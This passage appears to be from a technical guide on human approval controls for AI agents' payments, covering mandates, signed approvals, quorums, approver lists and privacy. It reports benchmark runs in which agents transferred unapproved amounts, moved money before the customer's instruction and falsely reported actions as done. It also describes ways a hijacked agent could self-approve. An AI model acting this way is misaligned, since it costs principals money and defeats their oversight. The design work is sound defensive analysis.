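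Deterministic code can still display text that doesn't match the mandate. In one of AP2's sample requests, for a $150 rabbit, the agent sends the text for the confirmation screen in one object and the mandates in another. If the surface displayed the text and signed the mandates without comparing them, the user could approve $150 and sign for $1,500. In AP2's description of the flow, the surface renders the mandates themselves, which is safer. A surface that accepts separate display text needs to check every figure in it against the mandate.

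Comparing the mandate with the current cart catches price changes. If the rabbit's price rises to $160 after the user signs, the merchant's latest checkout record has a different hash. AP2 requires the merchant to verify that the mandate matches that record, so the signed mandate no longer works and the user has to approve the new price.

AP2 notes that an ordinary checkout page can often replace direct mode, because the user is there to approve the purchase anyway. Direct mode's main advantage over that page is the signed record of what the user approved.

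### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, combines standing permission with approval of individual actions. The authenticator is a separate program that keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, where the agent can't read them. The approver signs the mandate with a passkey, a signing key that stays on a phone or computer and is typically unlocked with a fingerprint or PIN. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, and which actions need approval each time.

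Suppose a coding agent wants to publish a software package, which is an action on that list. The authenticator checks that the mandate allows it and sends a summary of exactly that action to the approver's phone. If the approver agrees, the passkey signs a hash of the request, which includes the service's address, a one-time challenge from the service, a counter, a hash of the mandate and the action itself. The service accepts each challenge only once, so nobody can reuse the approval for a later request. A company could put payments above $1,000 on the same kind of list, and the $1,400 payment would go to the approver's phone.

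Every signed request, which Ganesan calls an assertion, carries the two flags described earlier. The service checks the "within mandate" flag by comparing the action with the mandate it has on file, and it can verify the "human approved" flag using the approver's signature, which comes with it. An auditor can later separate the actions a person looked at from those that ran on the mandate alone.

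The service first verifies that nobody has revoked the agent's credential, that the address and challenge are correct, that the signature is valid, that the counter has gone up (a counter that hasn't suggests someone has copied the key) and that the mandate is current and allows the action. It checks the approval last, then issues a short-lived access token. The service would need to limit that token to the approved action, or the agent could use it for something else before it expired.

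Ganesan hasn't tested the design on users and leaves open whether people would read the prompts carefully.

### Checking again before the payment runs

An approval records a decision made at one moment, and circumstances can change before the payment goes out. Suppose the agent proposes the $1,400 payment at 9:05 and the approver accepts it at 11:40. In between, the company may have revoked the mandate, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand, or the supplier may have reported that its bank details were wrong. None of this alters the digest, because the proposed payment is still the same.

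The execution point should therefore ask several questions just before it sends the money:

- Does the saved payment still match the signed digest?
- Is the approval unexpired, unused and not cancelled?
- Is the mandate still in force, and does it still cover the payment?
- Is the payee still acceptable, and is the invoice still unpaid?

If the system has already reserved the money, the budget check has to count that reservation as belonging to this proposal. Otherwise the check could reject the payment the money was reserved for.

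LangChain's documentation for Deep Agents Code, a coding agent, describes a recheck of this type. In its "Auto" mode, a model reviews the agent's riskier actions, and each decision applies only to one conversation, one mode, one batch of actions and the exact actions in it. If the user switches to manual approval while the model is still deciding, its decision can't take effect, and the normal approval prompt opens instead. The program also asks a person if information is missing or an old decision is resubmitted. But the review doesn't cover what the agent's helpers, called subagents, do on their own.

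If the price changes, the payment is a new one and needs a new approval. If the printer supplier adds $35 for delivery, the total becomes $1,435 and the signed digest no longer matches. The same happens if the total falls to $1,380, which most approvers would happily accept. To avoid a second request, the approver could approve a maximum, such as "up to $1,450 to this account for this invoice", as the EU rule allows for unknown amounts. The margin should be small, because the agent can use all of it without asking again.

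### The Bank-World transfers

Agents don't reliably wait for approval when waiting is left up to them. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In some tasks, the agent had to submit a financial action to an approval queue and confirm that someone had approved it before going ahead.

In one run, an agent based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon had approval to transfer $43,650 but needed to transfer $51,800, so a revised request was in the queue. The agent read that this request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, $8,150 more than anyone had approved. In another run of the same task, the same model waited for the approval and then transferred the same amount, as the task required. These are single benchmark runs with no real money, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

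Rupawalla also counted approval failures on nine tasks. The agent carried out the action in 255 attempts, and 41 of those lacked a matching approval. Gemini failed this way in 17 of 64 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61. xAI's Grok 4.7 had no failures in 67 attempts, but Grok also played the bank employee in every conversation, which might have favoured it. Five of Sol's failures were payments $20.47 below the approved amount, which a company would probably mind less than an overpayment.

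An execution point that compared each transfer with the signed approval would have blocked all 41, whatever the agent's reason for going ahead. This is the main reason to run the check outside the agent, even if its developers have instructed it to wait for approval.

Later approval doesn't repair the mistake either. In another task, a customer wanted to keep some money for payroll and put the rest toward a loan but hadn't given an amount. One agent acknowledged this and put the entire $10,105.91 into the customer's ordinary account. The simulated bank manager later told it to leave the money there, which Rupawalla attributes to a limitation of the simulation. The run still failed because the task required the customer's instruction before any money moved, so even a correct guess would have failed. Once a payment has gone out, an approver can no longer prevent it and can only accept the result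 or try to reverse it.

A separate Bank-World task shows why a digest should cover each payment in a batch. Agents had to divide $40,000 among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, they paid out exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little. An approval tied only to the total and the partners' names, as in a literal reading of the EU's batch rule, would have remained valid for these payments.

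### Two answers at once

A request may reach an approver's phone, laptop and chat app at the same time, so the system may get more than one answer. OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design note for an AI agent whose actions people can approve from several apps, specifies that the first valid answer wins. The system keeps one database record for each request. An answer changes the record from "pending" to "allowed" or "denied" only if the record is still pending and hasn't expired, and the database checks and changes it in a single step. If someone taps "allow" on a phone just as someone else taps "deny" on a laptop, only one answer can take effect.

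Repeating the same answer does no harm, so an approver who taps twice on a slow connection doesn't approve two payments. If a later answer conflicts with the first, the system returns the decision already on record. The system marks a one-time permission as used in a separate single-step change, so the action can run only once and the original decision stays in the record.

This rule settles every conflict, but it can favour the hastier approver. If a colleague accepts the $1,400 payment and the person who knows the supplier refuses it two seconds later, the payment goes ahead. A company could instead let a refusal or cancellation override an approval until the execution point starts the payment. Delaying the payment by a few minutes would make this more useful, since people often notice a mistake just after approving. Once the payment has started, the company has to ask the bank or the supplier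 for the money back.

Single use also depends on a shared record of used approvals. Schrock points out that a signed approval can't prove on its own that nobody has used it elsewhere. If the company pays through two banks with separate execution points, and the approval doesn't name one of them, each could accept it once and the supplier would get $2,800. Both execution points need to check the shared record before they pay.

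### When nobody answers

Every proposal needs an expiry time. A proposal that expires too soon may lapse while the approver is in a meeting, but a longer window lets the facts become outdated and prevents the reserved $1,400 from being spent on other purchases. The 15 minutes in Schrock's example might suit a wire transfer that someone is waiting to release, but an ordinary invoice could reasonably wait until the end of the day.

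If an approval request expires, the payment should normally not go ahead. OpenClaw's note applies this rule whenever there is no explicit approval, whether because of a timeout, a cancelled task, a system restart or no way of reaching a reviewer. An answer that arrives at the exact moment of expiry is too late. After a restart, the database still holds the request, but the program has lost the details it needs to run the action safely, so it cancels the request to prevent a late approval from triggering the action. This is the intended design, but according to the note, settings in the released software could still turn a timeout into an approval.

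An approver who doesn't respond may be asleep, may never have received the message, or may have doubts and want to ask someone. If silence counted as approval, review mode would be automatic mode with a delay. A wrong payment is also usually harder to fix than a late one, since the agent can submit the $1,400 payment again tomorrow but may not be able to recover the money from a stranger's account.

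A company that would rather pay than wait should raise its review cap, so that it decides openly which payments need no review, rather than treat silence as approval. Paying without an answer can seem reasonable, because at the one-in-200 error rate used earlier, the average loss on an unreviewed $1,400 payment is $7, which may be less than the supplier's late fee. But that error rate assumes ordinary mistakes. Once an attacker knows that silence counts as approval, a hijacked agent can submit its payments on a Friday evening, and the error rate among unanswered requests will be much higher.

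Doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example if the agent proposes shutting down an overheating server. The principal can let that action run automatically under the mandate, or have the system quickly pass an unanswered request to a second approver. Under India's rules for recurring payments, a charge goes ahead unless the customer opts out. The customer approved those charges by setting up the mandate, not by staying silent, so they are automatic payments with advance notice.

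When a proposal expires, the agent can submit a new one, which needs its own approval. The execution point should limit how often the agent can resubmit, since an approver who gets the same request every 15 minutes may eventually accept it just to stop the requests.

### What the receipt proves

The receipt for the $1,400 payment should contain the digest, the approver's signature, the version of the mandate, the time and the result. In Schrock's design, the system also records each receipt in a log that lets outsiders detect later tampering. An auditor can then check the receipt without accessing the company's systems or relying on the approval service's operator.

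The proof shows only that a key registered to a particular approver signed this exact action and that the execution point recorded the approval as used. It doesn't show who held the phone, whether that person understood the request, or whether the payment was legal or sensible. The directory that links keys to people could also be wrong.

Schrock's receipt also doesn't prove that the money arrived. The company needs confirmation from the bank for that, and its records should distinguish payments it has sent from payments the supplier has received. Agents can report a requested action as completed. In one Bank-World run, an agent told a customer that the bank's claim on a truck "has been released" when it had only asked a colleague to release it.

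The execution point should also record refusals and expired requests. Ganesan's authenticator records every request it signs or refuses, with the reason, and links the entries so that a missing one can be detected. If the approver refuses the $1,400 payment and the agent then proposes two payments of $700 to the same account, the earlier refusal may be the only sign that something is wrong.

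## Who may approve, and when is the list of approvers fixed?

So far, one unnamed approver has decided on the $1,400 printer payment. Suppose instead that the company has three finance managers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and requires two of them to accept any payment above the review cap. The company has to record somewhere who they are, and its staff may change while a payment is waiting.

Systems identify approvers in different ways. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a guide for its payment platform, an administrator can choose individual team members as approvers, or everyone with a role such as Administrator or Analyst. Ripple's *Policies*, part of the documentation for a service that holds companies' digital assets, describes rules that combine roles with numbers of approvers, for example one operator, then two supervisors, then the chief financial officer. Dakota identifies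 approvers by their signing keys. Weavz's *Approvals*, which documents a product for pausing agents' actions, adds the option of asking the end user, whose account the agent may be using.

Approvers listed by name are the easiest to check, but someone has to update the list whenever staff change. A list of roles stays valid when staff change, but it lets whoever assigns the roles choose the approvers. A key ties each approval to a signature, but a manager who loses it can't approve anything until the company registers another. The choice can also affect who is notified of a request. Stripe emails only the reviewers whom an administrator has named individually, so a request sent to a role may go unnoticed until it expires after 14 days.

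### Excluding the agent and the requester

Separation of duties means that nobody approves their own request. This rule has to apply to the agent first, because an agent that could use an approver's key could approve its own requests, which would turn review mode into automatic mode.

A Dakota mandate takes effect only after a second signer approves it. According to Dakota's *Mandate signing*, that signer must belong to the signer group of a wallet that the customer controls. The bound signer, whose payments the mandate covers (usually the agent), can't cancel or amend the mandate, even to lower its own limits. This prevents a hijacked agent from cancelling a mandate and stopping payments that the company depends on, although it also prevents an agent from giving up authority that it could misuse.

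Dakota's rule covers approval of the mandate, after which payments run automatically. Stripe applies the exclusion to individual actions. If a company tags the API keys (credentials for programs) it gives to agents, Stripe by default holds those agents' refunds, subscription cancellations, payouts, currency conversions and outgoing payments for a reviewer. No user can approve their own request, so an account with a single team member can use approval rules only for agents' keys, which Stripe treats as separate actors from the administrator.

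This lets a sole trader check an agent's work, but it doesn't provide a second opinion on the trader's own decisions. A larger company can have the same gap. Suppose Ana asks the agent to order printers and the agent submits the payment. A system that checks only who submitted the payment would let Ana approve it. She might catch the agent's mistakes, but she would be judging her own request. A company that wants an independent decision should record whose instruction the agent followed and bar that person, as well as the submitter, from approving the payment.

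Ripple counts a human requester's signature as the first approval, and that person can't give another, according to its *Intents and approvals*. A program that submits a request doesn't count as an approver, according to Ripple's *Manage intents and approvals*. Under a rule requiring two approvals, a payment submitted by Ana would need approval from one more person, while the same payment submitted by the agent would need approval from two people.

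Two approvals may also come from one person. Dfns, a digital wallet provider, explains in *Policy Approvals* that a user's vote counts for every approval group the user belongs to. If a payment needs one approval from Operations and one from Compliance, someone in both groups could apparently satisfy the rule alone. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), a companion to the draft on approval receipts, requires approvals to come from different people using different keys. The key check catches one key registered under two names, but neither check catches one person with two registered identities and two keys. The company has to prevent that when it enrols approvers.

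The agent may have less obvious ways to approve its own requests. Dfns' *Build programmable approval policies* describes how a service account, which belongs to a program, can vote like any other approver. This is safe only if the agent can't control the account. Weavz can create links to approval pages, and it warns that these are "bearer links", which work for anyone who has them. If the agent is given the link to pass to a reviewer, it may be able to open the page itself.

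Conflicts can also arise after the principal has signed the mandate. In *From Passports to Power of Attorney*, McGuinness gives the example of an analyst whose agent is auditing expense reports. While the agent is working, the company makes the analyst a required approver for one of them, so the agent is now auditing a record that its own principal must approve, although nobody has changed the mandate. The system therefore has to check for conflicts on every proposal, even if the mandate's list of approvers never changes.

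### Three moments for fixing the list

The company could fix the list of approvers when it signs the mandate, when the agent submits a proposal, or only when someone votes. Suppose it signed the mandate in March, the agent proposes the printer payment on a Tuesday, and the approvers decide on Thursday. On Wednesday, Ben leaves the company, Dan joins as a finance manager, an administrator edits the approver group, and Chloe loses the phone that holds her signing key.

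| Wednesday's event | List fixed in the mandate | List fixed at the proposal | List read at the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben leaves | Ben stays on the list until the company signs a new version | Ben stays on the list for this payment only | Ben can't approve |
| Dan joins | Dan can't approve anything until there is a new version | Dan can approve later proposals but not this one | Dan can approve this payment |
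| An administrator edits the group | The edit has no effect | The edit affects later proposals | The edit affects this payment at once |
| Chloe loses her key | If the mandate lists keys, a replacement needs a new version | If the proposal lists keys, a replacement works only for later proposals | A replacement works once the company registers it |

Fixing the list in the mandate gives the principal the most control, because an administrator can't add an accomplice, but every staff change then requires a new signature. The company can stop Ben by disabling his account, but then only two of the three people on the list can respond.

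Fixing the list of approvers when a payment is proposed protects payments that are already waiting, but not later ones. If an administrator adds an accomplice on Monday, the accomplice will be on the list for a payment proposed on Tuesday. A hijacked agent could also withdraw its proposal and submit it again after the list changes.

Reading the list at the time of the decision handles ordinary staff changes best but gives the least protection against a dishonest administrator. It also doesn't settle whether Ben's vote still counts on Thursday if he accepted the payment on Tuesday and then left the list. The execution point needs a rule for this, because a vote from someone who retired is less worrying than one from someone dismissed for fraud.

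### What the documentation specifies

Dfns' *Approve transactions* states that the system reads group membership at each vote, so someone who joins the group while a request is waiting can approve it. In Software AG's *Changing the Membership of an Approver Group*, which covers an older workflow product, the list is fixed when the request starts. If an administrator then replaces approvers A and B with X and Y, A and B still decide that request, and X and Y decide later ones.

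Ledger's *Managing requests* describes another digital-asset service, which avoids the problem by blocking changes. An administrator can't edit a group while a transaction is waiting, and can't revoke a user who still has to approve it. If the user has already approved, the company can revoke them, but the transaction then fails, which is a cautious answer to the question about Ben's vote. However, a company that urgently wants to remove someone who still has to approve must first get the transaction approved or rejected.

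According to Privy's *Lifecycle of an intent*, updating a wallet cancels every proposal waiting on that wallet. Privy doesn't specify whether replacing an approver has the same effect.

A company can freeze the approvers' names, their role, the quorum or the whole policy version, and each choice protects against a different change. If it freezes only the role "finance manager", Dan can approve as soon as someone gives him that role. Kraken's *Policies, approvals, and governance*, which covers companies' shared accounts at a cryptocurrency exchange, describes freezing only the quorum. A pending request keeps the number of approvals required when it was created, but the company can give another member permission to approve it. An administrator therefore can't get a waiting payment through by lowering the quorum from two to one, but may be able to add an approver who is more likely to agree.

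Schrock's design freezes the most, because each approver signs a policy version that contains the names, roles and quorum. Adding a substitute for an approver on holiday would therefore invalidate all approvals already collected for payments waiting under that policy. This is safe but inconvenient, so the company should make such changes when few payments are waiting.

Dakota's mandates contain no list of approvers. In an earlier copy of Dakota's *Mandate Signing*, the customer signs the action, the mandate's identifier, the bound signer, the spending rule and the dates. The approvers are whichever other signers Dakota recognizes for that customer. Dakota presumably checks this when someone signs, but its documentation doesn't specify the timing.

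| System | Who can approve a pending request | How many must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Software AG | The people on the list at submission | Effect of a change not stated |
| Dfns | Anyone in the group at the time of the vote | Effect of a change not stated |
| Kraken | Members with permission, which can change while the request waits | The number that applied at creation |
| Ledger | The existing group, which nobody can edit while a transaction waits | Changing the administrators' quorum makes pending requests fail |
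| Schrock | The people named in the policy version | The number in the policy version |
| Dakota, for mandates | Any recognized signer except the bound one, at a moment not stated | One |
| Stripe, Ripple, Weavz | People with the chosen role, at a moment not stated | Effect of a change not stated |

For the systems in the last row, a company can find out safely by submitting a small payment, giving a colleague the role while the payment waits, and seeing whether that colleague can approve it.

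### How often can two of three approvers decide?

A quorum works only if enough approvers are available. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are each independently available 90% of the time. The chance that all three are available is 0.9³ = 72.9%, and the chance that exactly two are is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%. So at least two are available, and the request can be decided, 97.2% of the time.

If Ben leaves and the company doesn't replace him, both remaining approvers must be available, which happens 0.9² = 81% of the time. The share of requests that get stuck rises from 2.8% to 19%. It also rises to 19% if nobody leaves but Ana requested the payment and the system excludes her from approving it.

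| Approvals required | All approvers in post | After one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 81.0% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 81.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 94.8% |

AWS has a similar approval system for sensitive operations on cloud accounts. Its *Update an approval team* requires at least three approvers and two approvals, and recommends requiring fewer approvals than there are approvers.

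In practice, approvers' absences are correlated. Finance managers take the same public holidays, attend the same meetings and catch colds from each other, and they usually sign in through the same system. AWS's *Troubleshooting* describes an extreme case in which none of the approvers can vote because their company has deleted the identity system they use.

Suppose a shared cause makes all three managers unavailable 5% of the time, and each is independently available 94.7% of the remaining time, which keeps each manager's overall availability at 90%. Two of the three can then decide 94.2% of requests, compared with 97.2% if all absences were independent, so the share that gets stuck roughly doubles. Adding a fourth manager from the same office raises the share decided only to 94.9%, because nobody can approve during the shared absences. An approver in another office who signs in through a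 different system would help more.

A second approver is also expensive. In the earlier break-even example, one payment in 200 was wrong, and a review cost $3.50 and stopped 70% of wrong payments. If a single refusal ends the request, as it does at Kraken, Dfns and Ripple, a second, independent approver would stop 70% of the remaining 30%, or another 21% of wrong payments. The second review breaks even on a payment of $3.50 / (0.005 × 0.21), or about $3,300. By this measure, the $1,400 payment justifies one approver but not two.

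Besides catching ordinary mistakes, a quorum means that one stolen key or one dishonest manager isn't enough to release a payment. But each approver may assume that another has checked, and Schrock warns that requiring more people can make review worse by spreading responsibility. Schrock's draft therefore limits quorums to rare actions with serious consequences and recommends monitoring how quickly approvers sign and how often they refuse.

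### Deadlock

A request is deadlocked when fewer people can still approve it than the quorum requires. The deadlock is worst when any change to the list of approvers also needs those people's approval.

Kraken has two safeguards against this. It lets a company lock a policy so that nobody, including the account's owner, can change it alone, but only if at least one other member can approve future policy changes. It also refuses to save a policy that requires one approval if the only approver can also submit requests, because nobody could then approve that person's requests.

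The second safeguard, as Kraken describes it, covers only a quorum of one. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only approvers, both can submit requests, and the quorum is two. Any payment that either of them submits then has only one eligible approver, so it can't reach the quorum. Kraken doesn't mention a check for this case.

Kraken acknowledges that it doesn't yet check whether enough approvers remain when a company deactivates or removes a member. Requests that can no longer reach their quorum stay in the queue, and lowering the quorum doesn't release them because each request keeps its original quorum. The company has to reactivate the member or give someone else permission to approve. If that change also needs the missing approvers, the company has to contact Kraken's support team. Until Kraken adds the check, an administrator should count the remaining approvers before removing anyone.

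According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a team must approve any change to its own membership, and a missing answer counts as a rejection after 24 hours. New approvers must also accept an invitation. These rules let the team protect itself but make deadlock more likely. If too few members respond, the team can't approve replacements, and the company must ask AWS to recover the team. Privy's *Update key quorum* likewise requires the existing quorum to approve changes to its members or threshold.

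Companies can check for unresponsive approvers before they block a payment. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduced test requests that show which approvers respond, and AWS recommends running one every 90 days. A test would also reveal a manager who is still employed but no longer reads the messages.

The simplest remedy is to name substitutes in advance. If absences are independent, having Dan as a fourth approver would let the company decide 97.2% of requests even after Ben left. However, any of six pairs, rather than three, could then approve a payment, which gives an attacker more people to deceive. The mandate could instead let Dan vote only if someone hasn't answered within four hours. The execution point should measure those four hours itself, because a hijacked agent could falsely report that Ben was away.

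Escalation sends the request to someone more senior, who must have authority over payments of that size. It should replace a missing approver without lowering the quorum. Ripple's documentation describes a "breakglass" policy that overrides the normal rules in cases such as lost keys, but needs a high quorum of senior staff. UT Austin's *Authorization boundaries*, another set of course slides, recommends that such emergency routes have stronger identity checks, logging and a later review.

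If the list of approvers is out of date, the principal can sign a new version of the mandate. This doesn't require the missing approvers, but it works only if someone else has authority to sign for the principal. The agent should then resubmit its waiting proposals under the new version, so that nobody combines approvals from the old and new lists. Fireblocks suggests cancelling a blocked request and submitting it again, but the new request will also get stuck if the company still has too few active approvers.

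### Should removals and additions follow the same rule?

One possible compromise is to let removals from the approver list take effect at once but make additions wait for a new signed version of the mandate. This is an inference, since none of the systems discussed here states this rule for approvers. Dakota applies the same idea to payees. It says that "a guard against authority growing must never block you shrinking it", so a customer can always remove a payee.

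The rule handles two of Wednesday's events well. Ben can't approve anything after he leaves, and Dan has to wait until the principal signs. The wait slows things down, but it lets the principal decide whether to trust Dan. The rule also stops a dishonest administrator from adding an accomplice.

The administrator can still remove approvers. If the quorum is a fixed number, removing Ana and Chloe only blocks payments, but if it is "a majority of the list", Ben can then approve payments alone. The mandate should therefore state the quorum as a fixed number.

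Removing an approver can also make a bad payment easier to approve when a single refusal is enough to stop it. Suppose Ben and Chloe are willing to accept a fraudulent invoice and Ana would refuse it. If an administrator removes Ana, the other two still form a quorum and neither is likely to object. If Ana has already refused, her refusal should therefore stand, and the system should tell the principal about every removal while a payment is waiting. If Ben accepted the invoice before the company removed him, however, the safer default is to discard his approval and ask someone else.

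AWS comes close to this arrangement. Changing a team's list of approvers needs the team's approval, even for a removal, so the list changes slowly. But a company can quickly stop an approver from voting by disabling their account in its identity system.

Replacing a lost key should count as removing one approver and adding another. The company should disable Chloe's old key immediately and treat the new one like a new approver, because someone pretending to be Chloe could also report a lost phone. Just before it pays, the execution point should check that each approver's key is still valid. In Schrock's receipt design, the system checks a signature against the key that was valid when it issued the request, and the company's policy determines whether it also checks for later revocation. Without the revocation check, someone who found Chloe's phone on Wednesday might still be able to approve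 Tuesday's payment.

An identity administrator who can reset an approver's credentials can also try to vote as that approver. To prevent this, AWS (2026) began in February to require a six-digit code, sent to the approver's registered email address, before it accepts a vote. The code doesn't help if the administrator can also read the approver's email.

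## Who sees an action under review, and how can less be shown?

Everyone on the list of approvers can see the payments sent to them for review. This can expose private information when the payment is for a medical bill rather than, say, printers. Suppose an employer gives its staff a health allowance, and an employee, Maya, has an agent that pays her medical bills from it. Her mandate has a review cap of $1,000 per payment and a hard ceiling of $5,000 a month. Three finance managers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, review any payment above the cap, and two of them must accept it. If the agent proposes a $1,400 payment to a fertility clinic, all three learn that Maya is using the clinic, which she may not have told even her family.

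Other parties learn something too, some of them even when nobody reviews the payment.

| Party | What it typically learns | What it could do without |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | The clinic, the amount, the invoice and the agent's reason for asking | Details that software can check |
| Wallet provider | The clinic, the amount, the card and a hash in place of the bill | The other clinics Maya has approved |
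| Clinic | The patient, the treatment and the price | Maya's spending limit and the other clinics |
| Notification service | Whatever the message contains | Everything except that a request is waiting |
| Keeper of the log | Whatever each record contains | The clinic's name and the amount, if hashes can replace them |

The wallet and clinic rows follow AP2, in which the wallet provider (AP2's credential provider) checks the Payment Mandate and the clinic, as the merchant, checks the Checkout Mandate. Besides the payee, amount and card, the Payment Mandate can include fraud signals that the trusted surface has collected. According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the mandate the clinic receives covers the merchant and the items but doesn't constrain the price. That helps Maya, because a clinic that knew how much her agent could spend might charge more.

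Verifiable Intent, a framework compatible with AP2, follows the same principle. According to the FIDO Alliance, merchants, card issuers and dispute systems each get only the data they need, and no participant sees the full record. The agent is an exception in AP2 because it handles both mandates. Unless the agent runs on Maya's own device, the company that operates it can probably see everything.

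### How much does an approver need to see?

An approver can't judge a payment without details. If Ana sees only "$1,400, medical", she can check that the allowance covers it, but not whether the clinic exists, whether the account belongs to the clinic or whether someone has already paid the bill. However, showing more details reveals more about Maya, and adding approvers lets more people see them.

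This loss of privacy should count against a review. At the error and catch rates used earlier, one review of a $1,400 payment saves $4.90 on average and costs $3.50. If keeping the treatment private is worth more than $1.40 to Maya, the review does more harm than good. Her employer may overlook this because the privacy lost is hers.

Only two of the three managers need to accept the payment, so the system could avoid some disclosure by asking two of them first and asking the third only if one doesn't answer. If each manager is available 90% of the time, the third would get the request in 19% of cases (1 − 0.9²), and the system would send it to an average of 2.19 people instead of three. The company could still decide as many requests as before, but some would take longer.

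### Choosing who gets the request

The employer can limit approvers to people already entitled to the data, such as the staff who process medical claims. Nobody new then learns about the treatment. But this group is usually small, so absences delay more requests.

Details should also stay out of notifications. An email that names the clinic passes through the email provider's systems and may appear on a locked phone. The email could just say "a request is waiting", and the approver would sign in to read it. The approver then couldn't tell from the email which request is urgent, though it could include a deadline.

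Weavz's notifications to other programs include a redacted preview of the action, but never the full input or any login credentials. In its example, the preview hides an API key but shows the recipient's email address and the subject line. For Maya, the recipient is the sensitive part, so a filter that looks only for keys and passwords wouldn't help. A company can also restrict approvals to the Weavz dashboard, which avoids sending links that work for anyone who has them.

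Another option, which Weavz supports, is to ask the end user instead of an administrator. Maya already knows about the treatment and is the person most likely to notice a wrong clinic or price. If she were spending her own money, this would usually be the best choice. But the money is her employer's, and separation of duties is meant to prevent her from approving a payment that benefits her. Her approval protects the employer against the agent's mistakes but not against a false claim.

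### When nobody is eligible

These restrictions can leave nobody eligible to review an action. Suppose the employer is small and Maya is the only person who handles medical claims. She can't approve her own payment, and nobody else is entitled to see it.

| Response | What happens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The payment fails, and Maya pays the clinic herself or waits | The agent's help, and perhaps prompt treatment |
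| Redacted review | Chloe sees the amount and the results of automatic checks, but not the clinic | Part of the approver's ability to spot a mistake |
| Narrower automatic mandate | The agent makes one payment of up to $1,400 to this clinic, which Maya named in advance | Any human check of the payment itself |

Refusal is the safest default, since it risks neither the money nor Maya's privacy. But it most affects people with sensitive bills, who may have to choose between telling a colleague and paying out of their own pocket.

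A redacted review works best if software can check whatever the approver can't see. The execution point could confirm that the clinic has a licence, that the account belongs to it and that the invoice is unpaid, then show Chloe the three results without the clinic's name. She could still ask why the payment is so large or why it is the third this month. But if redaction halves the share of mistakes she catches, the $1,400 payment is no longer worth reviewing.

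Redaction also changes what the approval proves. Chloe signs a digest of the whole payment, including fields she never saw, so an auditor might later assume she approved the clinic. Weavz lists the hidden fields in each request, and the receipt should preserve that list. The optional hash of the display in Schrock's design would serve the same purpose.

A narrower automatic mandate suits a bill that Maya expects. But if someone at the company has to approve the mandate and it names the clinic, the company just learns about the clinic earlier. The employer could instead approve a general rule, such as one payment a month of up to $1,500 to any licensed clinic, without learning which clinic Maya uses. For a predictable bill, this is probably the best of the three responses, because the rule limits the loss to $1,500 a month. The employer could also avoid the problem by naming an outside claims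 administrator as an approver in advance.

### What the request itself reveals

A review request reveals information even if every field is hidden. In review-above-cap mode, Chloe knows that a payment waiting for her is above the $1,000 cap and no more than the $5,000 ceiling, since anything higher fails. If the bookkeeper later sees a payment to the clinic that nobody reviewed, it must have been $1,000 or less. Clinics often publish their prices, so knowing the range may be enough to distinguish a consultation from a course of treatment.

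Plain review mode doesn't have this problem, because every payment produces a request, whatever its amount. But if a company sends only medical payments to review, each request reveals that the payment is medical.

If a company also reviews a random sample of smaller payments, a review request is weaker evidence that a payment is above the cap. Suppose the company's agents make 100 payments a month, five of them above the cap. Reviewing 5% of the other 95 adds about five requests, so any given request has only about a 51% chance of being above the cap. At $3.50 each, the extra reviews cost about $17 a month. They also show approvers more payments, so this protects privacy only if the requests are redacted.

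### Selective disclosure in AP2

With selective disclosure, the agent can prove that Maya approved a payment without showing everything else she approved. Suppose her mandate allows payments to the fertility clinic, a dentist and a physiotherapist. In AP2, it works like this:

1. The agent drafts the mandate. Software pairs each name on the list with a random value, called a salt, and hashes the pair.
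2. The trusted surface shows Maya the three names. When she agrees, it signs a mandate that contains the three hashes instead of the names.
3. The agent stores the signed mandate, along with the names and salts.
4. To pay the clinic, the agent sends the wallet provider the mandate, the clinic's name and the clinic's salt.
5. The wallet provider hashes the name and salt and finds the result among the three signed hashes. This proves that the clinic was on the list Maya approved, while the other two hashes reveal no names.

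The clinic checks the Checkout Mandate in the same way. It sees its own name and the treatment Maya is buying, but not the alternatives she would have accepted. AP2 requires agents to reveal only what the check needs.

AP2 hides only part of a mandate. In its sample Payment Mandate, the payee list contains a hash, but the $200 maximum appears in plain text, so the wallet provider learns the limit as well as the price. The number of hashes also shows how many payees the user approved. To disguise that number, AP2 lets the trusted surface add decoy hashes.

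Even the signer's name can be revealing. *RFC 9901*, the internet standard that defines the format, gives the example of a vaccine certificate issued by a drug rehabilitation centre. Anyone who checks the certificate can guess why the holder was there. Similarly, a mandate signed by a company that supplies agents only to fertility patients would suggest that the user is one, however many fields it hid.

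The technique protects Maya from curious recipients but not from her own agent, which holds all the names and salts and could send them to anyone. AP2 lets the agent work out which fields each check needs, and suggests that a standard query language could help in future. Deterministic code should choose the fields, as with AP2's other checks.

The wallet provider also receives a hash of the clinic's bill. If it could predict every detail of the bill except the treatment, it could identify the treatment by hashing a version of the bill for each one on the clinic's price list and checking which hash matched. The bill therefore has to contain something unpredictable. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of the documentation for a shopping protocol designed to work with AP2, notes that AP2 is inconsistent about how to ensure this. One page requires a signature method with built-in randomness, while another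 accepts any method if the bill contains enough randomness of its own. UCP relies on a unique identifier for each checkout. This works only if the identifiers are hard to guess, so a simple counter wouldn't be enough.

### Hashes in the log

Whoever keeps the log needs to be able to prove what happened but usually doesn't need to read the details. Each log record in Racioppi's *Mandato* contains the time, the agent's request, the mandate that applied, the result of each check and the decision. Hashes can replace sensitive details of the request, such as the clinic's name. Racioppi calls them hash commitments because the company can't later claim the hidden value was different. If the payment is disputed, the company reveals the clinic's name, and an auditor hashes it and compares the result with the log.

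An ordinary hash protects a value only if nobody can guess it. A log reader who wants to know the amount can use a laptop to hash all one million sums from $0.01 to $10,000.00 in about a second. The clinic's name is even easier to find if there are only a few hundred candidates.

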